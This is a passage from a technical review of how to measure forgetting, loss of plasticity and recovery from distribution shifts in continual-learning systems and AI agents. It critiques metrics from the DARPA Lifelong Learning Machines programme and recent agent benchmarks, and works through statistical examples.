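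To measure it, a tester trains the long-running system and a new network on each successive task, with the same data and the same number of updates. The loss of plasticity on task k is

new network's accuracy on task k − long-running system's accuracy on task k

In the example series, using the freshly trained reference as the new network gives gaps of 0, 2 and 0 points under A, B and C. They show no sign of a trend, but three shifts are too few to detect a slow loss.

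For a system that adapts from unlabelled inputs, a copy reset at the start of each shift is a better comparison than a reference trained on labelled data. The labels give that reference better information to learn from, so comparing against the reset copy isolates the effect of age more cleanly. Suppose the copy started shift B at 62% and reached 90%, while the long-running system started at 66% and reached 88%. Earlier learning would then have raised the system's starting score by 4 points and lowered its final score by 2.

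Raghavan, Hostetler and colleagues (2020) make a similar comparison in *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks*. They define forward transfer as the difference in loss on new tasks with and without training on earlier ones. They say that positive values indicate useful transfer, but their formula subtracts the loss without earlier training from the loss with it, so useful transfer comes out negative. Reversing the sign makes the formula match their description.

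Some measures of plasticity count recovery from a temporary drop in accuracy as learning. De Lange and colleagues define windowed plasticity as the largest rise in accuracy within a set number of tests, averaged over all tasks, including old ones. If accuracy on an old task falls to zero and returns to 60%, the measure can count a 60-point rise even though the model has learned nothing new.

Luo and colleagues cite work that attributes lost plasticity to large weights left over from earlier learning, one of several proposed causes. Consistent with this, Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights substantially eased the problem, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. They also developed continual backpropagation, which gives new starting weights to a small fraction of the least-used units after each example and appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely.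 But a unit that is little used on current data might still matter for old data, so tests of such methods should also measure forgetting.

There is less evidence for large language models over long sequences of distribution shifts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that training on data like the original training text greatly reduces forgetting, even when the model generates that data itself, provided the model is large enough to hold both old and new knowledge. But most of its experiments add a single new task to models with at most 46 million parameters, and it notes that loss of plasticity may be a further problem when there are several tasks.

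### When forgetting does no harm

Final average accuracy weights every distribution equally, however likely it is to return. In the example matrix, the copy saved after B looks better than the final version because it averages 77% and the final version averages 75.25%. But on the data arriving in week 18, that copy scores only 60%, while the final version scores 76%.

Raghavan and colleagues instead judge a system by its expected loss over the tasks it will meet, which counts common tasks more heavily. The equivalent for accuracy is

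weighted accuracy = Σ w(j) R(T, j)

where w(j) is the expected share of future inputs from distribution j, and the shares sum to 1. If C supplies a share w of future inputs and the other three distributions share the rest equally, the final version scores 75(1 − w) + 76w and the copy saved after B scores about 82.7(1 − w) + 60w. The final version is better when w is above about 32%.

An old distribution that cannot return should have a weight of zero. If the company has scrapped the cameras that produced the original data, the 20-point loss on those data does not matter, and average forgetting over A and B alone is 11.5 points.

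After concept drift, forgetting may be necessary. A system that applies a new tax law correctly will score lower on last year's returns if the tester grades it against last year's answers. The old rule is worth keeping only if old cases, such as late returns for the previous year, can still arrive and the input shows which rule applies.

Weighting by frequency alone can undervalue rare conditions in which errors do serious harm. An epidemic disease may affect only 1% of a diagnostic system's patients over ten years, so the system's weighted accuracy would barely fall if it forgot the disease completely. The tester can multiply each weight by the harm an error would do, or require a minimum accuracy on every distribution that might return. If the minimum were 80%, the final version of the example system would meet it only on B.

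The harm from forgetting also depends on how quickly the system can relearn, and on whether an operator can restore a saved copy that still has the skill. Suppose the original data has a one-in-ten chance of returning, and that the example system would then score 70% in the first week, 80% in the second and 90% from the third. At 1,000 inputs a week, a return would cause 300 more errors than a constant 90%, so forgetting adds 30 expected errors. A method that prevented this forgetting but scored half a percentage point lower on C would make five more errors every week. If C lasted longer than six weeks, letting the system forget would result in fewer expected errors.

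## Judging whether recovery improves or worsens over the sequence

After two shifts, a system may cope better with a third because of what it has learned, or worse because it has lost some of its ability to learn. Only a sequence of shifts can reveal either change, but the results are easy to misread. In the example series, the system takes longer to return to 80% after each shift, which suggests that it is getting worse, yet its lead over the frozen copy at the start of each shift never shrinks, which suggests that it is getting better prepared.

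Researchers have tried to summarise changes in recovery over the sequence as a single score. A large American research programme abandoned its attempt, and in another attempt the worst system in the test received the highest score.

### The Lifelong Learning Machines programme

DARPA started its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2018 to develop systems that keep learning after deployment. Five research groups built systems for different simulated settings: a household robot, a drone, a driver of cars and motorcycles, an explorer of an open world, and a player of the strategy game StarCraft II. Baker, New and colleagues (2023) describe how the programme evaluated all five by the same method in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*. They did not try to choose the best system because the settings had too little in common.

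A *lifetime* is one complete run of a system. It alternates between learning blocks, in which the system trains on one task, and evaluation blocks, in which it stops learning and is tested on every task. In a *condensed* sequence, each variant of a task appears in one long learning block. A *dispersed* sequence splits the same total experience into three rounds of shorter blocks, randomly reordered each round. Condensed sequences mainly test whether a system retains what it has mastered, and dispersed ones test how it copes with frequent changes.

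*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) defines the programme's five metrics. Three use only the system's own scores, and the other two compare the system with an expert, a copy of it trained on a single task.

| Metric | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Average change in a task's test score since the system last trained on it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a task not yet learned, after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
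| Backward transfer | Score on a task already learned, after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Total score during training, divided by the expert's total for the same amount of training | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | Peak score divided by the expert's, times the expert's training time to its peak divided by the system's | 1 |

A value above a metric's threshold counts as evidence of lifelong learning. If deployment counts as the end of the first learning block, the example matrix gives performance maintenance of −10.7 points, forward transfer of 1.05 and backward transfer of 0.92. Only forward transfer is above its threshold. The expert-based metrics require a learning curve for each expert, which the example does not include.

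Sample efficiency multiplies relative performance by relative speed, so speed can make up for poor performance. A system that peaked at half the expert's score in a tenth of the time would score 5, well above the threshold. The transfer ratios depend on the starting score. New and colleagues recommend rescaling scores to run from 1 to 101, so that no ratio has zero in its denominator. On that scale, a 10-point rise gives a transfer of 11 if it starts from 1, but 1.2 if it starts from 50.

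The table shows the mean results for one version of each group's system. The household robot's task here is finding objects, and the driving and StarCraft results come from condensed sequences.

| System | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
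| Driving | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Exploration | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The systems transferred what they had learned better than they retained it. Baker and colleagues tested 18 configurations and report that 13 met the threshold for forward transfer but only 3 for performance maintenance. For all metrics together, their text gives 52 of 90 results meeting the threshold, while a table caption gives 45 of 85. Counting the results in their tables that lie above the threshold at the 5% significance level gives 49 of 90.

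The metrics helped the groups find weaknesses. In the first of three evaluations, the household robot's performance maintenance was −60.1, so its developers switched to a method designed to limit forgetting. The score rose to −14.0 in the second evaluation and 4.4 in the third. The robot's sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83 between the second and third evaluations, which Baker and colleagues take as a sign that robust learning and fast learning conflict. But the 1.88 had a standard deviation of 1.96 across runs, so this fall is weak evidence of a conflict.

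The driving system shows how early experience can hinder later learning. One of its components protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Because blocks are short in dispersed sequences, its developers suspected that the component was protecting skills the system had only half learned. They cut the protection to a tenth of its strength and compared 15 matched lifetimes. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, while sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, but this change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

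### The metric the programme discarded

The programme had a sixth metric, Performance Recovery, to measure whether a system gets faster at recovering, which the other five do not measure. The evaluators would repeatedly change something about a task the system had already learned, such as the weather on a driving route. After each change, they would count how much training the system needed to regain the level it had reached at the end of the previous block. They would then fit a line to the successive recovery times and reverse the sign of its slope, so that a positive score meant recovery was getting faster.

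New and colleagues record a recovery time of zero for a system that starts above its earlier level, and the block length plus one for a system that never regains that level. They recommend fitting the line with the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points and is less sensitive to extreme values than ordinary line fitting.

In the example series, the system regains its previous level of 90% two weeks after A arrives. It never regains 90% under B or 88% under C. Those shifts last six weeks each, so their recovery times are recorded as 7 weeks, one more than their length. With recovery times of 2, 7 and 7, the slopes between pairs of shifts are 5, 0 and 2.5. Performance Recovery is the negative of their median, −2.5, which means that recovery time typically grows by 2.5 weeks per shift.

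Both sevens come from the rule for unfinished recoveries. If B and C had each lasted 12 weeks and the system had stayed where it levelled off, the times would have been 2, 13 and 13, and the score would have been −5.5. The system would look more than twice as bad only because the tester watched it longer. The target also falls whenever the system settles at a lower level. After C it would need to regain only 76%, so a system in steady decline could seem to recover faster and faster.

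Baker and colleagues call the attempt to measure recovery unsuccessful. The metric relied on performance recovering after a drop, but in some systems it did not recover far enough. They connect this with reinforcement learning research in which a system's first experiences had a lasting effect on its final performance. Scores also varied so much that the evaluators found it hard to tell when a system had recovered, or which earlier level to compare it with. The metric needs many repetitions of a task, so they could not use it on sequences in which each task appeared only once.

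Noise is a particular problem because the metric is a trend in recovery times, each estimated from noisy scores. Baker and colleagues advise caution with all such second-order metrics. They considered a statistical test that is more reliable when results vary, but it required too much computation. New and colleagues had already concluded that the metric had "high variability and limited utility and informativeness". Both papers describe how the metric failed but give no Performance Recovery scores, so readers cannot judge how much it varied.

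*Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) lists recovery time after a task change as one of the metrics for lifelong learning. A single recovery time is less affected by noise than a trend in such times, if the tester uses a fixed target and reports unfinished recoveries as unfinished.

### Antifragility and the gas sensors

*Antifragility* is resilience that grows from one shock to the next. *RESMETRIC* measures it by calculating any chosen measure of resilience for each dip in performance and checking whether the values rise. The score is 0 if the values fall every time, between 0 and 1 if some rise and others fall, and 1 plus the average rise if they rise every time.

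*RESMETRIC* applied this score to four classifiers that identify gases from sensors whose readings drift as they age. One was never updated, one learned from each previous batch of data, one used a self-adapting learning loop, and one combined several models. The classifier that was never updated had by far the lowest accuracy, while the learning loop and the combined model performed best overall.

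The overall antifragility score was the average of the scores for three measures: the lowest accuracy in each dip, the recovery rate, and the accuracy after the dip as a share of the accuracy before. When dips were identified between local peaks, the worst classifier, which was never updated, had the highest antifragility and the learning loop had the lowest. When dips were identified between level stretches instead, the worst classifier again scored highest, with nearly twice its earlier score. The classifier that learned from the previous batch and the combined model both scored 0. The learning loop had only one dip, so its trend could not be measured.

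The developers had not expected these results, and they conclude that such a simple definition may not capture what people mean by antifragility. The worst classifier probably did so well because it had little accuracy left to lose, though the developers do not explain the result. Suppose a classifier that never adapts falls from 90% to 60%, then to 45% and 40%, where it is close to guessing. It keeps 67% of its accuracy at the first shift, 75% at the second and 89% at the third. Because these shares keep rising, its antifragility is about 1.11. The example system keeps 100%, 98% and 86% of its accuracy and scores 0, although it ends at 76% accuracy and the failing classifier ends at 40%.

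A system that already recovers from every shift within a day has almost no room to improve, and chance variation can make its scores fall. New et al. point out that Performance Recovery also tends towards zero over a long lifetime, once a system recovers almost immediately.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. The example system's lead over the frozen copy rises from 0 to 4 and then 5 points, an average increase of 0.025 from one shift to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. Its antifragility is 1.025 when measured by this lead, compared with 0 when measured by lowest accuracy. The lead better shows how well earlier shifts prepared the system, but it covers only the start of each shift, so a system could start each one further ahead and still recover more slowly.

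A tester who reports a trend should report the accuracy levels alongside it. Setting a minimum accuracy before calculating any trend would also keep a system that has already failed from ranking first.

### Recoveries that outlast the test

The example system's recovery time under shift C is censored at five weeks. Leaving it out gives an average of two weeks, based on the two completed recoveries of one and three weeks. That average is too optimistic, because the slowest recoveries are the most likely to outlast a test. Leaving out unfinished recoveries can also hide a decline, since a system whose recoveries get slower will have more unfinished ones towards the end of the sequence.

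A better estimate uses all the time the tester spent waiting for a recovery, which was 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 weeks. Two recoveries occurred in that time, so if the recovery rate is constant, the estimated rate is 2/9 per week and the estimated mean recovery time is 9/2 = 4.5 weeks.

A constant rate implies that a system five weeks into a shift is no more likely to recover in the coming week than one whose shift has just begun, and that all three shifts are equally hard. Neither assumption fits the example well, because accuracy climbs steadily during each shift, and even the freshly trained reference reaches only 76% under C, so the system may never return to 80% there. The estimate is also very imprecise. With two recoveries, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 1.6 to 37 weeks.

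A *survival curve* avoids the assumption of a constant rate. It shows the estimated share of episodes, S(t), that have still not recovered t weeks after the shift. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where the product runs over every time up to t at which at least one recovery occurs. Here dᵢ is the number of recoveries at that time and nᵢ the number of episodes still waiting just before it. An unfinished episode counts in nᵢ for as long as the tester observed it, then drops out.

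In the example, one of the three episodes recovers after one week, so the curve falls from 1 to 2/3. After three weeks, one of the remaining two recovers and the curve falls to 1/3, where it stays. The median recovery time is three weeks because that is when the curve first drops below 1/2. The curve cannot provide a mean because it never reaches zero.

To look for a trend, a tester can repeat the sequence many times and draw one curve for each position in it. Each curve shows the share of episodes in which the system has not yet recovered, plotted against time since the shift. If recovery is slowing, the curves for later shifts will be higher. This comparison is valid only if the reason for ending an observation is unrelated to the system's chance of recovering. If an operator rolls back any system that seems unlikely to recover, treating those episodes as ordinary censored ones assumes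 that they would have recovered as often as the rest. The curve would then be too low, and recovery would look too fast.

If the tester observes every shift for at least some fixed period, a simpler measure is the share of shifts from which the system recovers within that period. In the example, the system recovers from two of the three shifts within five weeks. This share gives less information about speed than a survival curve, but it requires no assumption about what happened after the test.

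### Why one order of three shifts cannot show a trend

In the example series, C is both the last shift and the hardest for the frozen copy, so the slow recovery from C could be due to the earlier shifts, the difficulty of C, or both. If recovery from C eventually took eight weeks, two opposite explanations would fit the record equally well, as the table shows.

| Order of shifts | Recovery times if only the kind of shift matters | Recovery times if only the position matters |
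|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 3, 8 | 1, 3, 8 |
| B, C, A | 3, 8, 1 | 1, 3, 8 |
| C, A, B | 8, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 8 |

The times are in weeks, listed in the order the shifts arrive. If the tester runs only A-B-C, they cannot tell the explanations apart with any statistical method, however many times they repeat the run. Repetition shows whether recovery from C is reliably slow when C comes third, but not whether it would be faster if C came first. Running the other two orders distinguishes the explanations immediately.

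These three orders still leave out some effects of one shift on the next. B comes right after A in two of them, but A never comes right after B, so if learning A helps with B, the results include that help but not the reverse effect. Adding the reversed orders, C-B-A, A-C-B and B-A-C, makes each shift come right after each of the others exactly twice. With more shifts, the tester can instead draw a new random order for each run, so that every position has the same difficulty on average.

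Baker and colleagues randomized the order of tasks and variants in the driving system's lifetimes, so its averages do not depend on a single sequence. They always gave the household robot its tasks in the same order, so its results might not hold for a different order.

A tester can also hold the shift constant and change only the history. To find out whether A and B prepared the system for C, the tester exposes newly deployed copies to C and compares their recovery with that of the system that has been through A and B. Both groups face the same data, so the difficulty of C cannot explain a difference in recovery. In the example matrix, the experienced system would start C ahead of a new copy, but the matrix does not show which would reach its final level first. This comparison measures the effect of only one history, and a different pair of earlier shifts might have the opposite effect.

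### Matching the severity of shifts

Another way to reduce the confusion is to make the shifts equally severe. The tester could weaken B and C until the frozen copy scores 70% on each, as it does on A. Press and colleagues similarly calibrated their image corruptions to keep the frozen copy's accuracy nearly level. The tester should also check that the freshly trained reference reaches about the same accuracy on each shift. Otherwise one shift might leave the system less accuracy to recover than another.

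Shifts with matching scores may still differ in how easy they are to learn. *L2EXPLORER* (Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world built for tests of this kind and used by the exploration group in the DARPA programme. A tester can change the lighting and the colours, positions and rewards of objects. If two tasks differ only in where objects tend to appear, the distance between the two distributions of positions can roughly measure how different the tasks are.

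Johnson and colleagues warn that such measures may not predict what a system can transfer between tasks. Tasks that look alike to a person may have little in common for a learning algorithm, and tasks that are similar for one algorithm may not be for another. Random orders are therefore still needed when shifts are matched for severity. Matching reduces the variation between shifts, which makes a trend easier to see, and random orders keep the remaining differences from being mistaken for a trend.

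### Runs, intervals and sample size

Because the recovery times within a run are not independent, a tester who runs a sequence of three shifts 12 times has 12 independent observations, not 36. Counting 36 would make the results seem more precise than they are. The tester can simply calculate one trend for each run, then use the average and spread of those trends to estimate a confidence interval. If some recovery times are censored, the tester can instead resample whole runs with replacement many times, recalculating the survival curves each time.

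Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes for each evaluation, which gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation from a threshold at the 5% significance level. They add that 11 is probably too few, since scores in reinforcement learning are often far from normally distributed. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 42 lifetimes.

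Across 33 lifetimes with condensed sequences, the driving system's performance maintenance averaged −0.24, with a standard deviation of 5.73. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to 1.8, so the system may have been forgetting or improving. In 30 dispersed sequences, the interval runs from −3.4 to −1.0, which is better evidence of forgetting.

Intervals also help check claims about a component's effect. The StarCraft group replaced a fixed schedule of consolidation phases with a detector that triggered one when the data changed. Performance maintenance in condensed sequences rose from −5.68 to −0.53, which Baker and colleagues describe as significantly higher. But their table gives standard errors of 2.13 and 4.49. If the two sets of runs were independent, the rise of about 5 points has a standard error of about 5, so it could easily be due to chance.

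A trend needs more data than an average. Suppose chance variation gives each recovery time a standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The standard error of a line's slope fitted to m equally spaced shifts is then

σ / √(m(m² − 1) / 12)

With σ = 2 weeks, the slope estimated from a run of three shifts has a standard error of 1.4 weeks per shift. Reliably detecting a slowdown of half a week per shift would take about 84 such runs. A run of ten shifts reduces the standard error to 0.22, so lengthening the sequence can reveal a trend with far fewer shifts in total than repeating a short one. The formula doesn't account for differences in difficulty between shifts, which add to σ when the order is random, or for any dependence between successive recoveries.

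A short sequence also makes false trends likely. If three different recovery times vary only by chance, they appear in increasing order one time in six. A tester who tried three unrelated measures would find such a rise in at least one of them 42% of the time. The tester should therefore choose the measure, the target and the direction of interest before the first run.

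## Measuring recovery in AI agents that act on the world

An *AI agent* takes actions towards a goal, such as editing files, paying invoices or moving objects, and usually chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. Its mistakes can change what it works on next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the file stays deleted after engineers restore the model. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a way to save and restore what agents work on, adds the examples of installing the wrong packages and writing wrong entries to a database.

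### What a rollback has to restore

A software agent can act on files, running programs and external systems such as a bank's servers. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery tool for agents in training, restores files and programs from a saved copy and keeps agents from touching external systems. Outside such a closed environment, restoring the user's computer can't reverse a payment the agent has made. Repeating the agent's actions when it is unclear where it stopped is also risky, because many actions take effect again each time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, warns that a restored system can look correct even though the agent has duplicated an effect elsewhere.

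If a rollback erases the agent's memory, the agent may repeat the mistake that made the rollback necessary. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's working text and its surroundings together but keeps notes from the abandoned attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) adds that some retained information may no longer be true. For example, an agent might remember creating a file that the rollback has removed.

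Comparing a system with its frozen copy, as earlier tests did, is also less informative when the system acts on the world. A tester can give a classifier and its frozen copy the same inputs in the same order, but two agents that act differently soon face different inputs. The tester can start both agents from the same saved state and compare how their runs end, but a step-by-step comparison means little after their first different action.

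### Distribution shifts for agents

Studies of recovery in agents use three kinds of disturbance: distribution shifts, faults the tester injects, and the agent's own errors. The measures so far cover only distribution shifts, but some methods for the other two also apply to shifts.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) points out that a shift can spread as an agent works. For example, a misread request can lead to a wrong action, whose result is also unfamiliar to the agent. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of change to an agent's tools. A tool may get a new name but work as before, which resembles covariate shift, or keep its name but do something different, which resembles concept drift. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies the first kind. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests agents on the second by changing what tools do mid-run.

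*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) builds a sequence of such shifts by deriving each version of a simulated shop or airline-booking system from the previous one and leaving the unaffected parts unchanged. This resembles a series of software updates more closely than a set of unrelated variants would, and it lets a tester see whether an agent keeps using what is still correct.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measured how much work agents did before and after a change, using 20 models in 18 environments. It counted tool rounds, which are turns in which the model calls tools and receives their results. The agents averaged 10.72 rounds per task over the three tasks before a change, 12.70 on the first task it affected and 11.21 on the fourth, by which point about three-quarters of the extra work had disappeared. Tool rounds measure effort, however, so an agent that had learned to give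 up sooner could produce the same fall.

### A robot that creates its own shifts

Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, studied simulated robot arms that perform three skills in a row, such as opening a drawer, placing a bowl on a plate and placing a bowl in a cabinet. The robot had learned each skill separately, always from a standard starting scene. When it performs them in sequence, the second skill may begin with a drawer open that was always closed during that skill's training. The robot's success at the first skill thus causes a distribution shift, specifically a covariate shift.

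On the ten hardest chains, the robot completed the first skill in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when started from their standard scenes. If the second and third skills had worked that well in the chain, about 55% of runs would have succeeded (0.885 × 0.79 × 0.79), so the skills' individual failure rates alone don't explain the drop. The drop is so steep partly because Wagh and colleagues selected chains on which the robot did badly. Across all 20 chains, it completed all three skills in 28.6% of runs.

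In a separate experiment, they reset parts of the scene directly in the simulator to find out which mattered. Success was 0.098 without a reset, 0.132 after resetting the arm, 0.212 after resetting the arm and drawers, 0.268 after resetting the arm and the other displaced objects, and 0.518 after resetting everything. The last figure is close to the 0.55 expected from the separate skills, so the changed scene accounts for most of the loss. Like a freshly trained reference, a full reset estimates what is attainable, but objects in a real scene can't be put back instantly.

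Their recovery method detects that the robot has stalled, uses a learned skill to return the drawer to its usual position, and lets the robot try again. They also fine-tuned the later skills on the imperfect scenes this process leaves. The table gives the share of runs that completed all three skills.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 0.076 |
| Return the arm to its start and retry | 0.129 |
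| Fine-tuning only | 0.114 |
| Restore the drawer | 0.175 |
| Restore the drawer, with fine-tuning | 0.265 |
| Full reset in the simulator | 0.518 |

### Why recovery methods need an equal-budget control

The second row of the table is an *equal-budget control*. It gives the robot the same allowance of extra attempts as the recovery method, but the robot only retries. Success rose from 0.076 to 0.129, although nothing had repaired the scene. Any method that gives a system more time will pick up some of this gain, so the fair estimate of what a recovery method adds is

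gain = success with the method − success with plain retries, for the same budget

Restoring the drawer seems to add 9.9 percentage points over no recovery, but plain retries account for 5.3 of these, leaving 4.6. For the version with fine-tuning, the same subtraction reduces the gain from 18.9 points to 13.6. The 13.6 points still do not isolate the effect of restoring the drawer, because no condition combined fine-tuning with plain retries. The evidence is also weak. With ten chains, the full method's advantage over no recovery was only just significant (p = 0.047), and neither of its two parts had a significant effect alone.

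The average also hides cases where restoring the scene was the wrong response. On one chain, an open drawer blocked the next skill, and restoring it raised success from 0 to 0.27, while retries left it at 0. On another, a later skill had to operate the drawer, and restoring the drawer undid that skill's work. Success fell from 0.25 to 0.10, compared with 0.20 for retries. A recovery method that can't distinguish damage the agent caused from changes the next step needs will sometimes undo progress.

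Wagh and colleagues also tried the approach on a real robot arm, which recovered in 3 of 21 attempts with restoration and in none of 19 without it. If restoration made no difference, all three successes would fall in the group with restoration about one time in seven. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

For software agents, the budget should include model calls, actions, elapsed time and human help, since a recovery method may use more of any of these. The robot experiment covers only two shifts per run, and the robot did not learn between runs, so the experiment measures recovery within a task. But the control applies to any test that gives the system more than one attempt.

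### Faults before, during and after an external change

Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error, tries again, and charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such cases by injecting a single fault into each run. The tasks included payments, database changes and messages, all in simulated business systems.

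An agent that fails after a fault may not have been able to do the task in the first place. To separate the two, they ran every trial twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeded in trial i without the fault and 0 otherwise, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. Then

conditional recovery = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

Conditional recovery is the share of trials that succeeded despite the fault, among those the agent could complete without it. In the main experiment, which tested two small Llama models with lost confirmations as the fault, agents succeeded in 83.5% of fault-free trials. Conditional recovery was 46.7%. A trial counted as recovered only if the task was complete and no effect had occurred twice, so paying the right bill twice was a failure.

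Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. In a further experiment with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, agents that only retried recovered in 78.44% of cases when the fault came before the external change. They recovered in 21.48% of cases when it came after the change but before confirmation, with the same tasks and retry rule. The difference is 57 percentage points, and its confidence interval is wide (28 to 85) because there were only 12 different tasks, each repeated.

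Four of the tasks had several steps, so a fault could also occur halfway through a change. The table shows conditional recovery on these four tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After it, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.2 | 0 | 43.1 |
| Label each request so that the server can spot a repeat | 77.4 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Check whether the change has happened, then retry | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

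A single recovery rate for these agents would depend mostly on when the tester chose to inject the faults. Checking first was the only method that recovered from a half-finished change, and it did so on only one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and went on to the next step. In a task that used Git, a system for tracking versions of files, an abandoned lock file blocked every further attempt. An agent may know exactly what went wrong and still have no permitted way to fix it. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after their main experiment, so its results need confirmation on new tasks.

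Labelling requests helped little because few of the servers checked the labels. When Sah and colleagues made every server in the 12 tasks discard repeated requests, without changing the models, conditional recovery from lost confirmations rose to 97.2% and duplicate effects disappeared. A recovery score therefore depends on both the agent and its surroundings, so testers who compare agents should connect them to the same servers.

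None of these faults is a distribution shift, because the data stay the same, the fault occurs once, and nothing persists for the agent to adapt to. But a shift can also leave an agent unsure what has happened. If an update changed the format of a payment service's replies, an agent might fail to recognise a successful payment and send it again. The paired design works for shifts too. A tester can run each task with the old and new versions of a tool, and measure recovery only on tasks the agent could do before the change.

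### What a recovery costs

Two agents can finish the same task after a disturbance while one does far more work. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured this difference in simulated robots, controlled by ten methods, that carried out 400 household tasks such as finding and moving objects. The experimenters disturbed objects, physical conditions and instructions. A reworded instruction that keeps its meaning amounts to a small covariate shift, but each disturbance is confined to one task. The study leaves out long-term adaptation, so its results do not show whether an agent handles a second shift better than the first.

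The first of its three main measures is *recovery cost*. In simplified form,

recovery cost = (1/W) Σ (time taken by step t / normal time) × g(t)

The sum runs from the step when the agent leaves its normal course to the step when it returns to acceptable progress. W is the work that would normally remain, so a detour counts for more near the end of a task. The excess effort g(t) combines extra planning, extra movement, and a term for lost progress and added risk, all relative to undisturbed runs at a similar stage.

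The second measure, stability, compares how erratically an agent behaves with and without a disturbance:

β = largest value of |erratic behaviour with disturbance − without| / size of disturbance

A lower β is better. Because β is a maximum, trying more disturbances can raise it but never lower it, so testers can compare agents only if they apply the same disturbances to each.

*Stress capacity* is the highest severity of disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which an agent's safety margin is still at least zero. To calculate the margin, the experimenters divide each of several results by its required level, or the required level by the result where lower is better. They then average the lowest few ratios and subtract 1. Averaging can hide a failure, because a high ratio can offset a low one. For example, if the two lowest ratios are 0.7 and 1.4 and only those are averaged, the margin is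 +0.05, although the agent has missed one requirement by 30%.

The table shows five of the ten methods. Lower values are better for recovery cost and β.

| Method | Success | Recovery cost | β | Stress capacity | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 3,374 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 4,390 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 4,846 |
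| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 3,670 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 3,084 |

Reflexion, in which the agent writes comments on its own failures, and CoPAL, which corrects its plans as it goes, succeeded almost equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. Success rates alone would not show this difference. But CoPAL took about 10% more simulated steps, so its lower recovery cost did not make it faster overall. If recovery cost is measured against a method's own undisturbed runs, a method that is always slow could appear to have a low recovery cost.

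ReAct had the lowest recovery cost but also the third-lowest success rate of the ten methods. The formula for recovery cost uses the step at which the agent returns to acceptable progress, so the cost is undefined for an agent that never does. Leaving out such cases would make a method that recovers only from easy disturbances look better than it is. Recovery cost also includes the effects of the agents' own mistakes. It averaged 11.6 even in undisturbed runs, compared with 36.3 in disturbed ones.

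For part of the scoring, a language model judge rates each agent's progress, choice of actions and efficiency. These ratings are used to calculate β, which in turn affects stress capacity. Recovery cost comes mainly from logs of the runs. The paper's main text reports no comparison between the judge and human raters, so β may partly reflect the judge's biases. For example, if the judge scored frequent replanning as progress, a hesitant agent would look steadier than it is. Testers can check for this by having people rate a sample of runs. *HB-Eval* (2025), another proposal for testing agents, reports an agreement of 0.82 between its judge and a human consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. However, that judge rates how clearly agents explain their reasoning, so its result is not evidence that the household study's ratings are accurate.

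Finally, the experimenters used the measures to guide improvements, but each change improved one measure and worsened another. A change meant to reduce recovery cost lowered it from 59.1 to 33.7, but the completion score fell from 0.89 to 0.82. One meant to help agents under severe stress raised completion from 0.83 to 0.92 but nearly tripled the recovery cost. A third, aimed at stability, improved β only from 0.679 to 0.677, while completion fell from 0.90 to 0.75. The paper counts this as an improvement in stability, but few users would accept such a large drop in completion for such a small gain.

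### Whether getting back on course leads to success

Most agents make errors even when a tester does not disrupt them. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in agents that operate phone apps. Their benchmark, GraceBench, maps the screens of ten apps and the actions that lead from one screen to another. For each of 169 tasks, part of the map contains the valid routes to the goal. The agent deviates when it leaves these routes and recovers when it returns to one. An agent would also count as deviating if it found a valid shortcut missing from the map. Language models labelled the steps, and human experts checked a sample of 10%.

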